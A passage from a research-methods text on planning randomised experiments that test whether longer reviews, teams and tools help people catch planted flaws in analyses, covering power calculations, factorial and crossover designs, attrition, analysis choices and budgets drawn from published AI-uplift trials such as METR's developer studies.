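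Wolbers and colleagues prefer the combined test if the parts express one broad idea, will probably either both work or both fail, and cost about the same. The short-session objection meets the first requirement, since it concerns institutions as a whole, but not the last. Two more reviewers triple the wage bill, while a piece of software may cost almost nothing, so an institution will want to know which of them it needs.

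A *factorial* design separates the effects of time, team and tools by varying each independently. A 2×2×2 factorial has eight conditions, ranging from one person with an hour and ordinary tools to a fully equipped team with six hours. To measure the effect of time, researchers compare everyone who had six hours with everyone who had one, whatever their team and tools. They then regroup the same participants to measure the effect of teams, and again for tools. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* calls this an analysis "at the margins" and recommends the design when one intervention is unlikely to change the benefit of another. That assumption is doubtful for review teams, as the discussion of interactions below explains.

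### Equal hours or equal labour

In a factorial experiment that varies both time and team size, researchers have to specify whether "one hour" means an hour per person or an hour of total work. If each person gets an hour, a team of three does three hours of work. For example, the slow searchers from the earlier table catch 40% of flaws in one hour and 77% in three. If three of them work separately and can all find the same flaws, together they will catch 77% in an hour. The team seems far better than one person working for an hour, but it has no advantage over one person working for three hours.

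Both comparisons are legitimate. An institution that must decide by Friday needs to know whether more people catch more problems in the same clock time. One with a fixed payroll needs to know whether the same person-hours are better spent putting three people on a report for a day or one person for three days. With equal person-hours, the team starts at a disadvantage because every member has to read the analysis before searching it. If reading takes 20 minutes, three people working an hour each spend one of their three person-hours on it, while one person working three hours spends only 20 minutes. The team can make up for this only through its members' different knowledge or through discussion.

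### How many teams

Each *flaw judgement* records whether one team or lone reviewer caught one flaw. To compare two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, each condition needs about this many independent judgements:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*) with a test at the 5% level. For a rise from 40% to 55%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 170.

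Seventeen teams with ten flaws each would supply 170 judgements, but they wouldn't be independent. A team with a good statistician will do well on most of the flaws, so its tenth result adds less information than a first result from a new team. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike the results from one team are, compared with results from different teams. At zero, the judgements are effectively independent. At one, every team catches all its flaws or none, so ten results are worth no more than one. The required number of judgements grows by the *design effect*:

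design effect = 1 + (flaws per team − 1) × intraclass correlation

With ten flaws and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Each condition then needs 170 × 2.8 = 476 judgements, or 48 teams. The short condition uses single reviewers instead of teams, so the example study needs 48 lone reviewers and 48 teams of three, or 192 people.

The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption. At 0.05, the study would need 25 teams per condition, and at 0.4 it would need 79. Giving each team more flaws helps little, because more results from the same team provide no information about how much teams differ from one another. At a correlation of 0.2, each condition would still need 41 teams with 20 flaws per team, and at least 34 with any number of flaws.

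The size of the rise matters even more:

| Rise in the catch rate | Independent judgements per condition | Teams per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 108 |
| 40% to 55% | 170 | 48 |
| 40% to 60% | 94 | 27 |

An earlier section suggested that the plan might require a rise of at least 20 points to count as support for the objection. The table doesn't show that 27 teams are enough to test for this. If the true rise is exactly 20 points, about half of all studies will measure less than 20, however large they are. With 48 teams per condition, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 10 points either way. A measured rise of 15 points would therefore show that full review helps, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25 points. For a study of this size to show fairly reliably that the gain exceeds 20 points, the true gain must be about 35.

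False alarms need a similar calculation. Suppose both conditions really have a false alarm rate of 20%, and results on sound analyses cluster within teams to the same degree. With 96 units, a one-sided test at the 5% level would then have about a 75% chance of ruling out an increase of 10 percentage points.

The replication games give a rough idea of the precision such numbers provide in practice. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, the share of known errors missed was four percentage points higher for AI-assisted teams than for human-only teams, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 points lower to 14 points higher. Because that interval includes zero, even 68 teams of qualified researchers were too few to establish which kind of team missed more.

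### Using the same teams twice

In a *crossover* design, every team works under both conditions. It might spend one hour on each of ten analyses and six hours on each of the other ten. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains that differences in people's general ability no longer add to the uncertainty, because the researchers compare each person with herself. On the assumptions above, and if every team gains equally from extra time, a crossover with five flaws in each condition would need about 28 teams in total instead of 96.

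The saving depends on avoiding *carry-over*, which occurs when work in the first condition affects results in the second. Carry-over is likely with reviewers. Someone who has spent six hours discovering that an AI system botches its merges will check the merge first when she has only an hour.

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of flaws in a short review and 55% in a long one, and half the teams do the long reviews first. If those teams then catch 50% in their short reviews, the average for short reviews rises to 45%, and the measured benefit of time shrinks from 15 points to 10. Randomising the order doesn't remove this bias unless people learn as much from the short reviews as from the long ones. Researchers can check for it by comparing only the reviews each team did first, but that discards half the data and most of the reduction in sample size gained by having every team do both.

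A crossover works better for comparing tools than for comparing amounts of time, provided that the tool doesn't teach its users lasting habits. It works poorly for comparing team sizes, because people who have just worked with a doctor and a programmer will remember what those colleagues looked for. Separate groups are safer for the main comparison in the example study.

### Flaws that every team shares

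Every team in the example study reviews the same ten flaws, so neither condition gets easier ones. But the ten flaws are a sample, and another ten might have given a different result.

Judd and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem in psychology, where everyone in an experiment may see the same faces or memorise the same words. Researchers often average over the words and analyse only the differences between people. Judd and colleagues say this produces far too many false positives if the researchers want to draw conclusions about words in general.

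Suppose six hours instead of one raises the catch rate by 15 points on average, but by more for some flaws than for others, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Extra time might do wonders for an error buried in the code and nothing for a misunderstanding of the statistical method. With ten flaws, the luck of the draw alone gives the average gain a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points. The chance of detecting the rise, for someone who wants to generalise to other flaws, is then approximately:

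| Teams per condition | Flaws in the study | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 | 56% |
| 96 | 10 | 70% |
| 48 | 40, of which each team reviews 10 | 73% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 89% |

These figures are slightly optimistic, because ten flaws give only a rough estimate of how much the gain varies. Using 40 flaws helps a little more than doubling the number of teams, and it adds no work for any team. The researchers would divide the flaws into four sets of ten and give each set to 12 teams in each condition, so that differences in difficulty between the sets cancel out.

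Ignoring the variation between flaws is worse than having too few of them. If extra time made no difference on average across all flaws, but the gain still varied as described, an analysis that treated these ten flaws as the only ones of interest would report a significant effect 14% of the time instead of 5%. With 96 teams per condition, it would do so 22% of the time, because adding teams gives a more precise estimate of the average gain on these ten flaws, which can differ from the average across all flaws.

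The analysis therefore needs separate terms for teams and flaws:

log-odds of a catch = baseline + condition + team + flaw + flaw-by-condition

The log-odds transformation keeps predicted catch rates between 0% and 100%. The team term allows for some teams being better than others, and the flaw term for some flaws being harder to catch. The flaw-by-condition term lets the benefit of a full review differ from flaw to flaw, and this term corrects the excess of false positives. This is a *mixed model*, which treats the teams and flaws as samples from larger populations and the condition as fixed by the researchers. The researchers should convert the result back into percentage points, because few readers think in log-odds.

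As a simpler check, the researchers give each team one score, the share of its flaws that it caught, and compare the average scores in the two conditions. This accounts for clustering within teams but supports conclusions only about these ten flaws. If the simple comparison is significant and the mixed model's result isn't, the gain probably depends on a few flaws, and a table of catch rates for each flaw will show which.

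No statistical model can make up for an unrepresentative set of material. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the twelve published studies in the replication games were a small, non-random selection, which limits how far their results apply to other research. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that replications should use new material, and often more of it, as well as new participants. The flaws held back from the example study could be the new material for its replication.

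### When the parts only work together

A 2×2×2 factorial with 96 units, 12 in each of the eight conditions, has 80% power to detect a 15-point effect of time, teams or tools. Each comparison puts 48 units against 48, as in the two-condition study, so the factorial seems to answer three questions with the same number of units that study uses to answer one.

The critics may instead mean that five extra hours do little for one person with a text editor but a great deal for an equipped team that can divide the work. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. The CONSORT and SPIRIT *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* quotes a trial of lumbar punctures in newborns that used a factorial design because the researchers saw no plausible reason for the baby's position to change the effect of the needle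 technique. In a review study, critics do have a plausible reason to expect an interaction.

Interactions are hard to detect because they are differences between differences. To test whether time helps teams more than individuals, the researchers have to estimate the gain for teams from half the data and the gain for individuals from the other half, then subtract. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows that the result has twice the standard error of a main effect, which is the average effect of one factor. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times the sample, and one half as large needs 16 times. In each row below, six hours instead of one adds an average of 15 points:

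| Gain for individuals | Gain for teams | Difference between the gains | Units needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 30 points | 30 points | 96 |
| 7.5 points | 22.5 points | 15 points | 384 |
| 11.25 points | 18.75 points | 7.5 points | 1,536 |

An affordable factorial can therefore test the claim that time helps only teams, but not the claim that it helps teams somewhat more. If the last row describes the true effects, a study with 96 units has only about a 10% chance of finding a significant interaction. When it does find one, the estimated difference will average about 26 points, more than three times the true difference of 7.5.

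Some definitions of an interaction make the required sample look smaller than others do. *Optimizing Self-Monitoring in a Digital Weight Loss Intervention (Spark)* describes a 2×2×2 trial with 176 participants, 22 in each condition, and gives the same detectable size, 0.53 standard deviations, for main effects and interactions. With that sample and the dropout the trial allowed for, two effects would have to differ by about 1.06 standard deviations for the difference to be detected with the same power. The protocol's figure for an interaction must therefore refer to half the difference between the effects. Researchers planning a review study should state the interaction in percentage points, as in the table, so that critics can judge whether it is the interaction they had in mind.

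In the strongest version of the critics' claim, reviewers improve only when they have a team, tools and time together. Suppose they catch 70% of the flaws in that condition and 40% in each of the other seven. Each factor then appears to add only 7.5 points when averaged over the other two. The study has about a 29% chance of detecting each of these effects, and the same chance of detecting the three-way interaction. But a comparison of the condition with all three factors and the condition with none, with 12 units in each, has about an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point difference. A study with only those 24 units would have the same power.

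The researchers should therefore ask the critics to predict, before the study starts, whether time, teams and tools each help separately or only together. If the critics say separately, the factorial is the efficient test. If they say only together, the comparison between short and full review is much better. That comparison is also the safer choice if they won't say, because it can detect a large gain from the whole combination however the parts contribute. A useful third condition is one person working for six hours with the full set of tools. If those people do as well as the teams, the institution doesn't need the teams. This condition would need another 48 people.

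The plan also has to define "the effect of time", since the effect for individuals with ordinary tools may differ from the average over all conditions. In a study this small, a large interaction will often fail to reach significance, so it is unsafe to test the interaction first and report only the averages if it isn't significant, as some researchers do.

### Assigning people to conditions

For the two-condition study, the researchers can assign people at random within each profession. With 64 statisticians, 64 programmers and 64 doctors, 16 of each would work alone, and the rest would form 48 teams with one member from each profession. Whoever enrols participants shouldn't know the next assignment, or they may steer a promising candidate towards the teams.

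In the factorial, the researchers would form the teams first and then randomly assign each team's time and tools. With only 12 units in each condition, chance could easily put most of the experienced ones in the same condition. *When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?* notes that small, complex factorial trials are prone to such imbalances, and mentions *minimisation* as a remedy. In minimisation, a computer assigns each new team to whichever condition would leave the groups most alike, usually with some randomness so that nobody can predict the assignment. The organisers of the replication games took the simpler precaution of forming teams separately for Stata and R users and for in-person and online participants. They then compared teams that had used the same software at the same event, and so had worked on the same paper.

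### Scoring without knowing the condition

Scorers have a lot of influence over the result. At Lucent, only 18% of the issues recorded at meetings were true defects, while 60% concerned readability or coding style and 22% needed no change. Porter and colleagues relied on the code's author to classify the issues, through a repair form and an interview. The author had attended the meeting and knew the size of the team, so an author who believed in large teams could have counted more of their issues as true defects.

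The example study already hides the condition from its scorers. They should also receive reports from both conditions in a mixed order, because people's standards shift as they work through hundreds of claims. After scoring, each scorer can guess which condition each report came from. If the guesses are right 80% of the time, the concealment has failed, and someone should remove more clues and rescore a sample. The statistician can also write and run the analysis without knowing the conditions, using data labelled only "A" and "B".

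### Looking at the results early

Organisers of a study that takes months will be tempted to look at the results before the end. Porter and colleagues published a preliminary report on the Lucent experiment in September 1994, when they had completed 17% of the planned inspections. They warned that they had too few data for a definite verdict, but reported that two teams of two seemed the most effective arrangement. In the final results, however, two teams of two found no more defects than a single team of two. The researchers had also expected about 100 inspections by the end of 1994 but had only 88 by December 1995, so early forecasts of a study's size deserve some caution too.

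Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false positive. If the researchers test at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, that chance rises to about 8%, and with five evenly spaced tests it is about 14%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, they can set a much stricter threshold for the early test. For example, they could stop halfway, after 24 teams in each condition, only if the p-value is below 0.005, and otherwise require a p-value below 0.048 at the end. Under the guidance on factorial trials, researchers should state in advance who will see the interim results and who will decide whether to stop. In the example study, both roles should go to someone who neither recruits participants nor scores reports.

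The statistician can take a much less risky early look by estimating the intraclass correlation halfway through, without comparing the two conditions' average catch rates. If the correlation turns out to be 0.3 instead of 0.2, each condition will need 63 teams instead of 48, and the researchers will still have time to recruit them.

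## Keeping participants in the study and in their assigned condition

The sample sizes above assume that all 192 people start the study, finish it and follow the rules of their condition. Some won't, and the harm to the study depends on when and why they leave.

### Where the losses happen

Suppose 400 people hear about the example study and 208 decline. If they decline before the random assignment, the comparison between lone reviewers and teams stays fair, because chance alone decides who works alone and who works in a team. But the result applies only to the kind of people who take part. If most of the people who decline are professional document reviewers, the study may provide little evidence about that group.

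*Attrition*, the loss of participants between assignment and the end of the study, can bias the comparison between conditions. Someone assigned to 120 hours of work is more likely to drop out than someone assigned to 20. These losses can even make a longer review appear to help when it has no benefit. Suppose teams doing a longer review and lone reviewers doing a shorter one both catch 40% of the flaws on average. If the 12 weakest of the 48 teams, which would have averaged 20%, drop out, the other 36 average 47%, and the longer review appears to add seven percentage points.

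Some participants stay but do only part of the work. If team members put in four hours per analysis instead of the assigned six, the study measures the benefit of a four-hour review. Comparing participants by the hours they worked doesn't solve this, because those who put in all their hours may be more careful reviewers anyway.

When participants break the rules of their assigned condition, they usually make the conditions more alike. Suppose an AI assistant raises the catch rate by 15 points, but 10% of the reviewers assigned to ordinary tools secretly use it too. The measured benefit falls to 13.5 points. Similarly, if a reviewer working alone with a one-hour limit thinks about an analysis overnight, that condition becomes more like the one with extended time.

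For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how access to AI affects people's performance. They classify AI use in the control group as a problem that other fields know well but that the usual remedies don't adequately address here, partly because so many everyday tools now include AI.

### METR's second developer study

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had several of these problems at once. Its first study, in early 2025, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second study that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers described each task they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for that task. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

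METR (2026) considers the results unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

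Developers decided which tasks to withhold before the random assignment, so the comparison was still fair for the tasks they submitted. But if people withhold the tasks on which AI would save them 18 hours, the study measures AI's effect only on the remaining tasks.

Developers also dropped tasks after assignment. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks would have taken the longest, the measured average time without AI is too short, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

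METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks developers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, and that the lower pay probably contributed. Both changed between the two studies, so their effects can't be separated using this data.

In the raw results, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the true benefit is probably larger. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD tried to estimate how much larger. The measured saving was 6% overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those that benefited most, the saving would be about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured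 a large saving, and warns that no such calculation can truly correct for missing data.

METR proposes six ways forward, each with a drawback:

| Proposal | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | Higher hourly cost, and no evidence about long periods of work |
| Data from ordinary work, such as public code and AI transcripts | No random assignment, so heavy users of AI may differ in other ways |
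| Questionnaires and time-use studies | People misjudge how much time AI saves them |
| The same fixed tasks for everyone | Developers work on tasks they didn't choose |
| Tests of AI agents on their own | No measurement of people |
| One condition per developer instead of per task | More developers refuse to join, and the study has less power |

METR itself points out the drawbacks of questionnaires and of assigning whole developers. The others follow from the designs.

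The example study uses fixed tasks, so participants can't withhold an analysis. But it keeps each person in one condition, so METR's warning about refusals applies to any version that tests an AI assistant. A reviewer who uses AI every day may not accept three weeks without it, and those who do accept may be the people an assistant would have helped least. Researchers should ask both the people who decline and the people who join how often they use AI, and compare the answers.

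### An eight-week laboratory trial

Most participants stayed in a much longer study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on biology tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI systems. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours), compared with 120 hours per team member in the example study. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 sessions, 64 in each condition.

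The researchers accepted only people who were available for the whole study and willing to work in either condition. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI before being randomly assigned to a condition, so people who wanted to learn about AI had less reason to leave if they were placed in the control group.

Participants used laptops and phones that the researchers provided, and the two groups worked in separate spaces. Filters on the devices and the network blocked AI for the control group. Participants could not use email or messaging, post questions on online forums, or study the tasks at home, though they could read the forums. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI, in at most a quarter of the sessions, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The true number may be higher, because the filters couldn't stop anyone from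 using AI on their own computer in the evening.

Researchers running a study with remote reviewers can't copy most of this, since any reviewer can open a second laptop. They will depend more on an exit survey, and should promise reviewers that nobody will lose pay for admitting they broke a rule. The time limit is easier to enforce, because the review software can close each analysis after an hour.

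Hong and colleagues say that participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, but don't give the amounts. Mercor's *Chemistry Specialist* (2025), a recruitment advert that appears to be for this trial, offered $333.33 a week and $1,000 for finishing. The advertised period was several weeks longer than the actual trial, so the final terms may have differed.

Active Site, the nonprofit behind the trial, is running another eight-week project this autumn. According to Active Site's *Research Protocol Technician* (2026), the project pays $26.25 an hour plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400. It lets people who fall ill make up the days, but doesn't allow holidays of more than three days or personal devices at work. Make-up days would suit the example study too, because otherwise one person's flu could make a team miss several joint meetings.

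A bonus for finishing keeps people in the study whether they are doing well or badly. *Molecular Biology Technician*, an advertisement for a six-week job that the same organisation, Panoplia Laboratories, posted under its earlier name, offers $1,000 only if the tasks succeed. In a review study, a bonus like this would give struggling teams a reason to leave once they thought they had missed too many flaws. However, a bonus for finishing may keep people who have stopped trying. Paying part of it each week would reduce the pressure on someone who wants to leave. People who withdraw should also keep their pay for the hours they have worked, as Hong and colleagues promised their participants.

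### A course that lost a quarter of its students

Students had less reason to stay in the four-week statistics course that Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Access*, because taking part was voluntary and didn't affect their official grades. Of the 57 students who enrolled at the University of Tehran, seven didn't complete the first week, before the researchers assigned groups. The other 50 were divided into three groups, which practised without AI, with free use of AI, or with AI and rules for using it well. The final analysis left out students who had missed two or more weekly topics, which reduced the sample to 37. The laboratory trial required more time and kept more people, which suggests that pay helps, though the two studies differed in many other ways.

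The seven students who left early did little harm to the comparison because they had not been assigned to a group. The example study could begin with a practice analysis and assign only the people who finish it. Those most likely to quit would then tend to leave before assignment, when their leaving would not bias the comparison.

The 13 later losses are more worrying. The groups lost 4 of 17, 5 of 17 and 4 of 16 students, and a statistical test showed no sign of a difference (p = 1.000). But with groups this small, a test can miss a large difference. If one group of 17 had lost four students and another had lost ten, the difference wouldn't have been significant at the 5% level. Equal losses can also bias the comparison if students drop out for different reasons. Students without AI might drop out because they are stuck, and students with AI because they are bored, which would leave stronger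 students in the first group and weaker ones in the second. Among the 37 who remained, two of the groups differed by nearly half a standard deviation on one of the first week's scores. Amanlou and colleagues don't consider this a large imbalance, but it could explain part of a later difference.

Amanlou and colleagues moved four students between the two AI groups for the main comparisons, because the students' conversations with the AI resembled those of the other group. This may bias the comparisons, since students who choose to ask for hints instead of answers might have learned more anyway. The researchers had not assigned the groups at random either, and they report only an association between guided use and better scores.

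### Pay, co-authorship and secondment

Money attracts people with spare time and few better-paid alternatives. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates in science and engineering. That suited a trial of novices, but a study of institutional review needs experienced statisticians and doctors, few of whom will give up three weeks of ordinary work for a student's wage.

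The replication games offered co-authorship instead of pay, which attracts academics, particularly those who need publications, but means little to a bank's auditor. Participants who will become co-authors may also care how the study turns out, so the researchers should wait until those participants have finished before telling them which result would support the objection.

Employers can also lend staff to the study on their normal salary. Of the three options, only this one reliably brings in people who review documents for an institution, and it can supply whole teams whose members already know one another. Lent staff are less likely to leave because the study is part of their job. None of the Lucent developers withdrew. But the employer decides whom to lend, and may send its best reviewers to protect its reputation or just whoever it can spare. It may also recall them when work gets busy.

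The researchers could recruit through all three routes, assign people at random within each, and compare the results. If lent staff gain 20 points from the full review and paid students gain five, the average gain would be inaccurate for both groups.

### When a team loses a member

A three-person team is more likely to lose a member than a lone reviewer is to leave. If each member has a 10% chance of leaving, the chance that all three stay is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, so 27% of teams lose someone. In the example study, that would be about 13 of the 48 teams. Lone reviewers work a sixth as long. If they leave at the same rate per hour, each has less than a 2% chance of leaving, and the study will probably lose only one of the 48.

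Dropping every incomplete team is the simplest response, but it would discard a quarter of the teams and could leave mainly those that got on well or found the work easy.

Replacing a team member who leaves is realistic, because institutions do the same. But the newcomer has to catch up and may notice things the others no longer see, so a team of three ends up with ideas from four people. The replacement should have the same profession as the person who left, work only the remaining hours and start with a new analysis.

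Teams could also begin with four people, which would cut the chance of ending up with fewer than three to about 5%. But two-thirds of the teams would then finish with four members, and the study would no longer be testing teams of three. A shared reserve is cheaper. About 14 of the 144 team members would leave on average, and 20 reserves would be enough about 95% of the time if any of them could fill any gap. The study would need a few more if each team must have a statistician, a programmer and a doctor. Reserves must also be willing to wait for weeks without knowing whether they will work, so the researchers may have to pay them for waiting.

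Teams can also carry on short-handed, with only a small drop in the average share of flaws caught. By the pooling formula from earlier, three independent reviewers who each catch 40% of the flaws catch 78% together, and two catch 64%. Even if everyone who leaves does so on the first day, the average over all 48 teams falls only to about 74%. The drop could be larger in real teams, particularly if the only doctor leaves.

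A reasonable rule for the example study is to replace anyone who leaves in the first week and let teams continue short-handed after that. The researchers should write this rule into the plan before the study starts, so that they can't choose to replace members of promising teams but not weak ones. A team that ends up with one member still counts as a team in the analysis.

### Analysing people by assigned condition

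Medical researchers call this *intention-to-treat* analysis. It counts all participants in the condition they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they followed its rules. Researchers then measure the effect of assigning people to a full review, including the effect of some of them not doing it properly. Moving or removing people afterwards would undo the random assignment.

In the laboratory trial, the main analysis covered all 153 participants and counted those who left as having failed any task they had not completed. A second analysis covered only the 128 with good attendance. On one task, the p-value was below 0.05 only in the second analysis (0.025, compared with 0.059 in the main one). Hong and colleagues had chosen the main analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick the more impressive result.

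Scoring dropouts as failures makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose 16% of the units in each condition of the example study drop out at the start and score zero. Catch rates of 40% and 55% would then fall to about 34% and 46%. Recruiting 58 units per condition would leave 48 after the losses, but detecting the smaller difference takes at least 66 per condition.

If the researchers know how many people broke the rules, they can also estimate what the effect would have been if everyone had followed them. In the earlier example, everyone in one group used the AI assistant and 10% of the other group used it secretly. Dividing the measured 13.5 points by 0.9, the difference in use between the groups, gives the original 15 points. This works only if the assignment affects the catch rate solely through use of the assistant. It also depends on people admitting what they did.

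### Worst-case bounds

A missing team might have caught every flaw or none. Researchers can calculate the result under both assumptions to see how much the losses could matter. Suppose two lone reviewers and eight teams leave the example study without submitting anything:

| | Finished | Catch rate of those who finished | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone reviewers | 46 of 48 | 40% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
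| Teams | 40 of 48 | 60% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

For the teams, the lowest possible figure is 40 × 60% / 48, or 50.0%, and the highest, which adds eight perfect scores, is 66.7%. The gain is 20 points among those who finished, but it could be as small as 7.5 points (50.0 − 42.5) or as large as about 28 (66.7 − 38.3). The losses therefore can't explain the whole gain. However, these bounds don't allow for chance, which adds roughly ten points of uncertainty either way in a study of this size. The researchers should calculate the same bounds for false alarms.

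If 14 teams had left, the worst case would have been no gain. This is another reason to keep the 13 or so teams that lose a member, since dropping them would reduce the worst-case gain to almost zero.

Partial results from teams that leave narrow the bounds on the gain, so teams should submit each report as soon as it is ready. If each of the eight teams had reviewed half of the flawed analyses before leaving and caught 60% of those flaws, the gain would be between 12.5 and 25 points.

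The extremes are also unlikely, so it helps to calculate how poorly the missing teams would have had to perform to change the conclusion. With the lone reviewers at 40%, the gain stays above 15 points unless the eight missing teams would have caught less than 30% of the flaws, half the rate of the other teams. Such a low rate would be hard to believe if they left because of illness or a new job, but quite plausible if they left because they couldn't understand the analyses. The researchers should therefore ask everyone who leaves why, and have someone who hasn't seen the results classify the answers.

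## Costing the study and economising

Few researchers run human studies of this size, largely because they are expensive. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who named lack of time, funding and participants as the main barriers to research with people. A study with teams and long reviews needs more of all three than a study with one-hour sessions.

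### The cost model

total cost = reviewer hours × hourly rate × (1 + dropout allowance) + packages + judging + tools + coordination

For the example study, with 48 lone reviewers, 48 teams of three and 20 analyses each, the reviewer hours are:

- lone reviewers: 48 × 20 × 1 hour = 960
- teams: 48 × 20 × 3 people × 6 hours = 17,280

The total is 18,240 hours, 95% of them for the teams. The reviewers would cost $2.74 million at $150 an hour, the rate METR paid in its first developer study. They would cost $0.91 million at the $50 it paid in the second, though the lower rate probably discouraged some developers from taking part. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts at designing machine-learning experiments and valued the experts' time at $119 an hour. At that rate, the reviewers would cost $2.17 million.

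The other items are rougher guesses. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of their tasks took 30 hours to design and build. A planted error probably takes less time, but sound analyses need expert checks too. According to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), experts received about $100 an hour to write and validate GPQA, a set of difficult questions for testing AI. If the example study prepares 30 flawed candidates and ten sound analyses, at 30 hours each and $100 an hour, the 40 packages cost $120,000.

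The 96 units produce 1,920 reviews. If two scorers each spend 15 minutes on every review, scoring takes 960 hours. If one review in ten reports an unlisted flaw, and two experts must each spend an hour examining it, that adds 384 hours, bringing the total for judging to 1,344. The best guide to the coordination needed is the eight-week laboratory trial, which according to METR (2026) took four people's dedicated work for over a year. The table includes four coordinators at an assumed $100,000 each.

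In that trial, 16% of participants left early or missed too many sessions. If 16% of the units in the example study left, on average halfway through, replacing them would add about 10% to the total cost of reviewers' pay.

| Item | At $150 an hour | At $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay | $2,736,000 | $912,000 |
| Dropout allowance (10% of pay) | $274,000 | $91,000 |
| Making and validating packages | $120,000 | $120,000 |
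| Judging reports | $134,000 | $134,000 |
| Tools ($100 per participant) | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| Coordination | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $3.68 million | $1.68 million |

METR says most of the laboratory trial's costs were fixed, so adding another AI model for the recruited participants to use would have been straightforward. A review study doesn't have this advantage, because pay is the largest cost at either rate and someone who has already seen the ten flaws can't search for them again with a new assistant.

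A stricter statistical standard would raise the cost further. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the significance threshold for new causal claims at 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gain would then require 81 units per condition instead of 48, which would raise reviewers' pay to $4.62 million at the higher rate.

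### Why the factorial is cheaper

The 2×2×2 factorial also has 96 units and 192 people, but only a quarter of the units are teams with six hours per analysis:

| Units | Hours per unit | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 lone reviewers, one hour | 20 | 480 |
| 24 teams, one hour | 60 | 1,440 |
| 24 lone reviewers, six hours | 120 | 2,880 |
| 24 teams, six hours | 360 | 8,640 |
| All 96 | | 13,440 |

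Half of each group has the additional tools. Reviewers' pay comes to $2.02 million at $150 an hour or $0.67 million at $50, about a quarter less than in the two-condition study.

The factorial saves money but weakens the comparison critics care about most, between six-hour teams and one-hour reviewers. It has 24 of each instead of 48, which raises the smallest gain it can reliably detect from 15 points to about 21. If time, teams and tools work only in combination, that minimum rises to 30 points, as calculated earlier.

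### Completed studies and published budgets

The example study would be large, but not unprecedented:

| Study | Person-hours | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing game, reviewing team only | 280 | 40 + 160 + 80 |
| Replication games | about 2,000 | 288 people × 7 hours |
| Example study, factorial | 13,440 | as above |
| Example study, two conditions | 18,240 | as above |
| Eight-week laboratory trial | about 23,900 | 153 people × 39 sessions × 4 hours |

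The auditing game's figure includes 40 hours for the practice game but leaves out the reviewing team's preparation and all the work of the team that built the models. The replication games' figure is a maximum, because teams could leave early.

The laboratory trial has the most useful published budget. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $80 per scheduled hour, all costs included. The example study would cost $92 per reviewer hour at the lower rate of pay and $202 at the higher one. METR argues that the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger barrier than money, and points out that building LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for testing AI, cost $2.9 million. However, researchers outside well-funded organisations may be unable to afford either.

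Shorter studies cost far less. *CentaurEval* (2025) paid 45 expert programmers about $40 each, plus $480 for AI coding tools. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) budgets $11,000 to $15,000 for a planned one-hour experiment with 750 people recruited online. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to measure how virologists working together perform on a test of virology knowledge. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about 247 hours, fewer hours than one six-hour team works in the example study.

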